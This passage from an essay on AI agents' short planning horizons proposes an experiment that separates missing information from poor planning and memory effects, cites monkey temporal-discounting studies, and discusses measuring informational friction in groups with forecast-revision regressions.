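The prior variance is 10,000, as before, and the evidence noise is 40,000 without delivery records and 2,500 with them. Let the planning noise be 25,000 for a weak planner and 2,500 for a strong one. The agent then values the $120 order as follows:

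| | Without records | With records |
|---|---|---|
| Weak planner | $16 | $32 |
| Strong planner | $23 | $80 |

Only the strong planner with records prefers the order to the $40 sale. Giving the weak planner a memory doesn't change its choice, and neither does replacing it with the strong planner without keeping records. A developer who tried only one of these improvements could wrongly conclude that it was irrelevant. The example assumes that the agent knows how unreliable its planning is and adjusts for it. A purely greedy agent wouldn't consider the later payoff at all.

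Planning and information are also hard to separate. Wang and colleagues' agents look ahead by reading further along a map that was available all along, and an unread record is a kind of informational friction. A record can also improve planning, as it did for the Haunted Inn agent, which already had the rules it needed. A good test must therefore distinguish an agent that lacks facts from one that has them but doesn't work out what they imply.

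### A test with five conditions

A researcher could test the four positions on one agent by changing only the information it receives and keeping its model, goal and tasks fixed. In each trial, the agent would choose between a sale that pays today and an order that pays later. The researcher would vary both profits and the delay, and set the average profit on orders to zero so that ignorance doesn't make the agent look patient. Taking the sale must not free up money for other deals, or a patient agent might rightly prefer the sale.

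The researcher can then estimate how strongly the choices respond to each payoff. If an extra dollar of later profit affects the choice only a fifth as much as an extra dollar today, the agent's discount on the later payoff is D = 0.2. For a delay of t days, the matching daily discount factor is

d = D^(1/t),

which gives 0.85 for ten days, as in the original shop example. The researcher should repeat this for several delays, because as-if discounting doesn't usually follow a constant d.

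The five conditions are:

- **No memory:** the agent sees only today's offers.
- **True memory:** it also gets an accurate log of earlier orders.
- **Irrelevant text:** it gets a log of the same length from an unrelated business.
- **Altered record:** it gets the true log with some outcomes changed, much as Liu and colleagues replaced rounds in *The Memory Curse*.
- **Complete information:** it gets every fact that determines the order's profit and delivery date, including what other agents will do if that matters.

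The irrelevant text is needed because a log also lengthens the context. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) points out that researchers often confuse task length, context length and memory persistence, although each can vary without the others.

The table gives the predictions of the four positions.

| Condition | Evidence lengthens the horizon | Drift stops the process early | Memory adds short-sightedness | Information was never the cause |
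|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Short | Short | Sometimes longer than with a long log | Short |
| True memory | Keeps lengthening as records accumulate | Lengthens, then levels off | Shortens once the log grows long | Stays short |
| Irrelevant text | Same as no memory | Same as no memory | Same as no memory, unless length alone does harm | Stays short |
| Altered record | Choices follow all the evidence in the log | Choices follow mainly recent entries | Choices follow old entries despite newer evidence | Choices hardly change |
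| Complete information | Long | Long | Long without the old log, shorter with it | Stays short |

The complete-information condition tests whether missing information contributed to the short horizon at all. If D stays at 0.2 when the agent has every relevant fact, more memory of the same facts can't raise it. If D rises close to 1, the agent wanted the later money and could plan for it, so missing information was the cause. A partial rise would suggest that missing information was only part of the cause.

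If the horizon stays short, the researcher can also give the agent the order's final profit. If the agent then chooses patiently, it had trouble with the calculation. If it still takes the smaller sum, it probably doesn't value the later money. Giving the final profit first would be a mistake, because doing so would supply the missing facts and do the agent's planning at the same time.

To test the third position, the researcher should also run the complete-information condition with the old log included. If the log shortens the horizon of an agent that already knows everything relevant, the memory itself is causing harm. The researcher should also swap the order of the options and, before fitting any discount factor, check that the agent becomes more willing to wait as the later payoff grows.

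### What the monkeys didn't know

Experiments on monkeys provide a precedent for this approach. In *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, Blanchard and Hayden (2015) had four rhesus monkeys do two tasks in the same sessions. In one, the abstract task, a monkey chose between a small drink soon and a larger one up to six seconds later. A blank wait after the drink made every trial equally long, so choosing the smaller drink did not bring the next trial sooner.

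The monkeys still acted as if a drink lost half its value in 1.3 to 2.6 seconds. The fitted discount rates fall as the delay grows, but even at six seconds they are between 12% and 14% per second, above the 10% that Gabaix and Laibson cite.

In the foraging task, a monkey could stay in a "patch" and get a drink after 0.6 seconds, but each drink was smaller than the last. It could also leave, wait between 4.8 and 12.8 seconds without a drink, and start again with a full-sized one. If the monkeys had discounted as steeply as they did in the abstract task, they would have stayed far too long. They actually left close to the time that maximizes the rate of drinking, although three of the four stayed slightly too long when outliers are excluded.

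Experience had not made the monkeys patient in the abstract task. Three had trained on it extensively for an earlier study, and the fourth had completed 10,067 practice trials. *Postreward delays and systematic biases in measures of animal temporal discounting* (Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden, 2013) suggests that the monkeys had seen the wait after the reward thousands of times without understanding what it meant for their choices. An agent with a long log could likewise fail to work out what its records mean for its own choices.

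The closest parallel to the complete-information condition is an earlier experiment in *Explicit Information Reduces Discounting Behavior in Monkeys* (Pearson, Hayden and Platt, 2010), in which monkeys discounted less when they received explicit information. This is better evidence for the informational view than the foraging comparison, because foraging differs from the abstract task in more than the information available. Monkeys evolved to forage, so they may plan better when they do it.

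Results for other species are mixed. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* (Carter, Pedersen and McCullough, 2015) found in two experiments that people also made better decisions when a choice resembled foraging. But *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, as its title indicates, reports no such contrast.

### Measuring the friction in a group

A group can respond slowly even if each of its members would pass the five-condition test, because the members may doubt one another. Economists measure this kind of friction with a regression that Coibion and Gorodnichenko applied to professional forecasters in 2015. It takes the average forecast of a group and asks whether the latest revision predicts the remaining error:

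outcome − average forecast = K × (average forecast − previous average forecast) + noise.

Both forecasts concern the same outcome. If K is positive, the group tends to revise in the right direction but not far enough.

In the simple case, the agents forecast something their own behaviour doesn't affect, such as the demand for mugs. Suppose demand turns out to be ten orders above the previous average forecast. With a gain of g = 0.23, the agents on average revise by 2.3 orders, which leaves an error of 7.7. The coefficient is the ratio of the two:

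K = (1 − g)/g.

K is about 3.4 at g = 0.23. If the agents had nine independent readings a day instead of one, g would be 0.6 and K would be 0.7.

A single rational agent should have a coefficient of zero. It knows its own last revision, so if that revision predicted its error, it could have corrected the error already. The average forecast can have a positive coefficient even when every agent is rational, because no agent knows the others' private signals. Running the regression on each agent separately therefore helps distinguish two explanations. If K is positive only for the average, the agents are using their own evidence well but don't share it. If K is positive for individual agents too, they are giving too little weight to new evidence, as the models that kept repeating obsolete facts did.

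The coefficient is harder to interpret when the agents forecast their own group's behaviour. Angeletos and Huo proved that K still rises with noise but falls as the strategic weight s rises. Applying their formula to the mug example, with the noise held constant, gives these results:

| Strategic weight s | K | First response to a shock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 23% |
| 0.495 | 2.6 | 12% |
| just under 0.99 | 2.4 | 7% |

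K falls slightly while the group's response becomes much weaker. When agents care a lot about matching one another, each relies less on its own signals, so average behaviour moves less after a shock. The agents' private signals then matter less for forecasting that behaviour, and one agent's information reveals less about another's error.

As a result, very different groups can have the same coefficient. A K of 2.8 could mean that a group makes 23% of the full response on the first day if s is zero, but only about 6% if s is near its maximum. Anyone measuring K in a team of AI agents therefore also needs to know how much each agent's best action depends on what the others do.

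A low K doesn't prove that a group is well informed either. If all the agents read the same log and use it well, K should be close to zero even if the log is wrong, because they all make the same error and their revisions don't predict it. A researcher could detect this by comparing the size of the group's errors with and without complete information.
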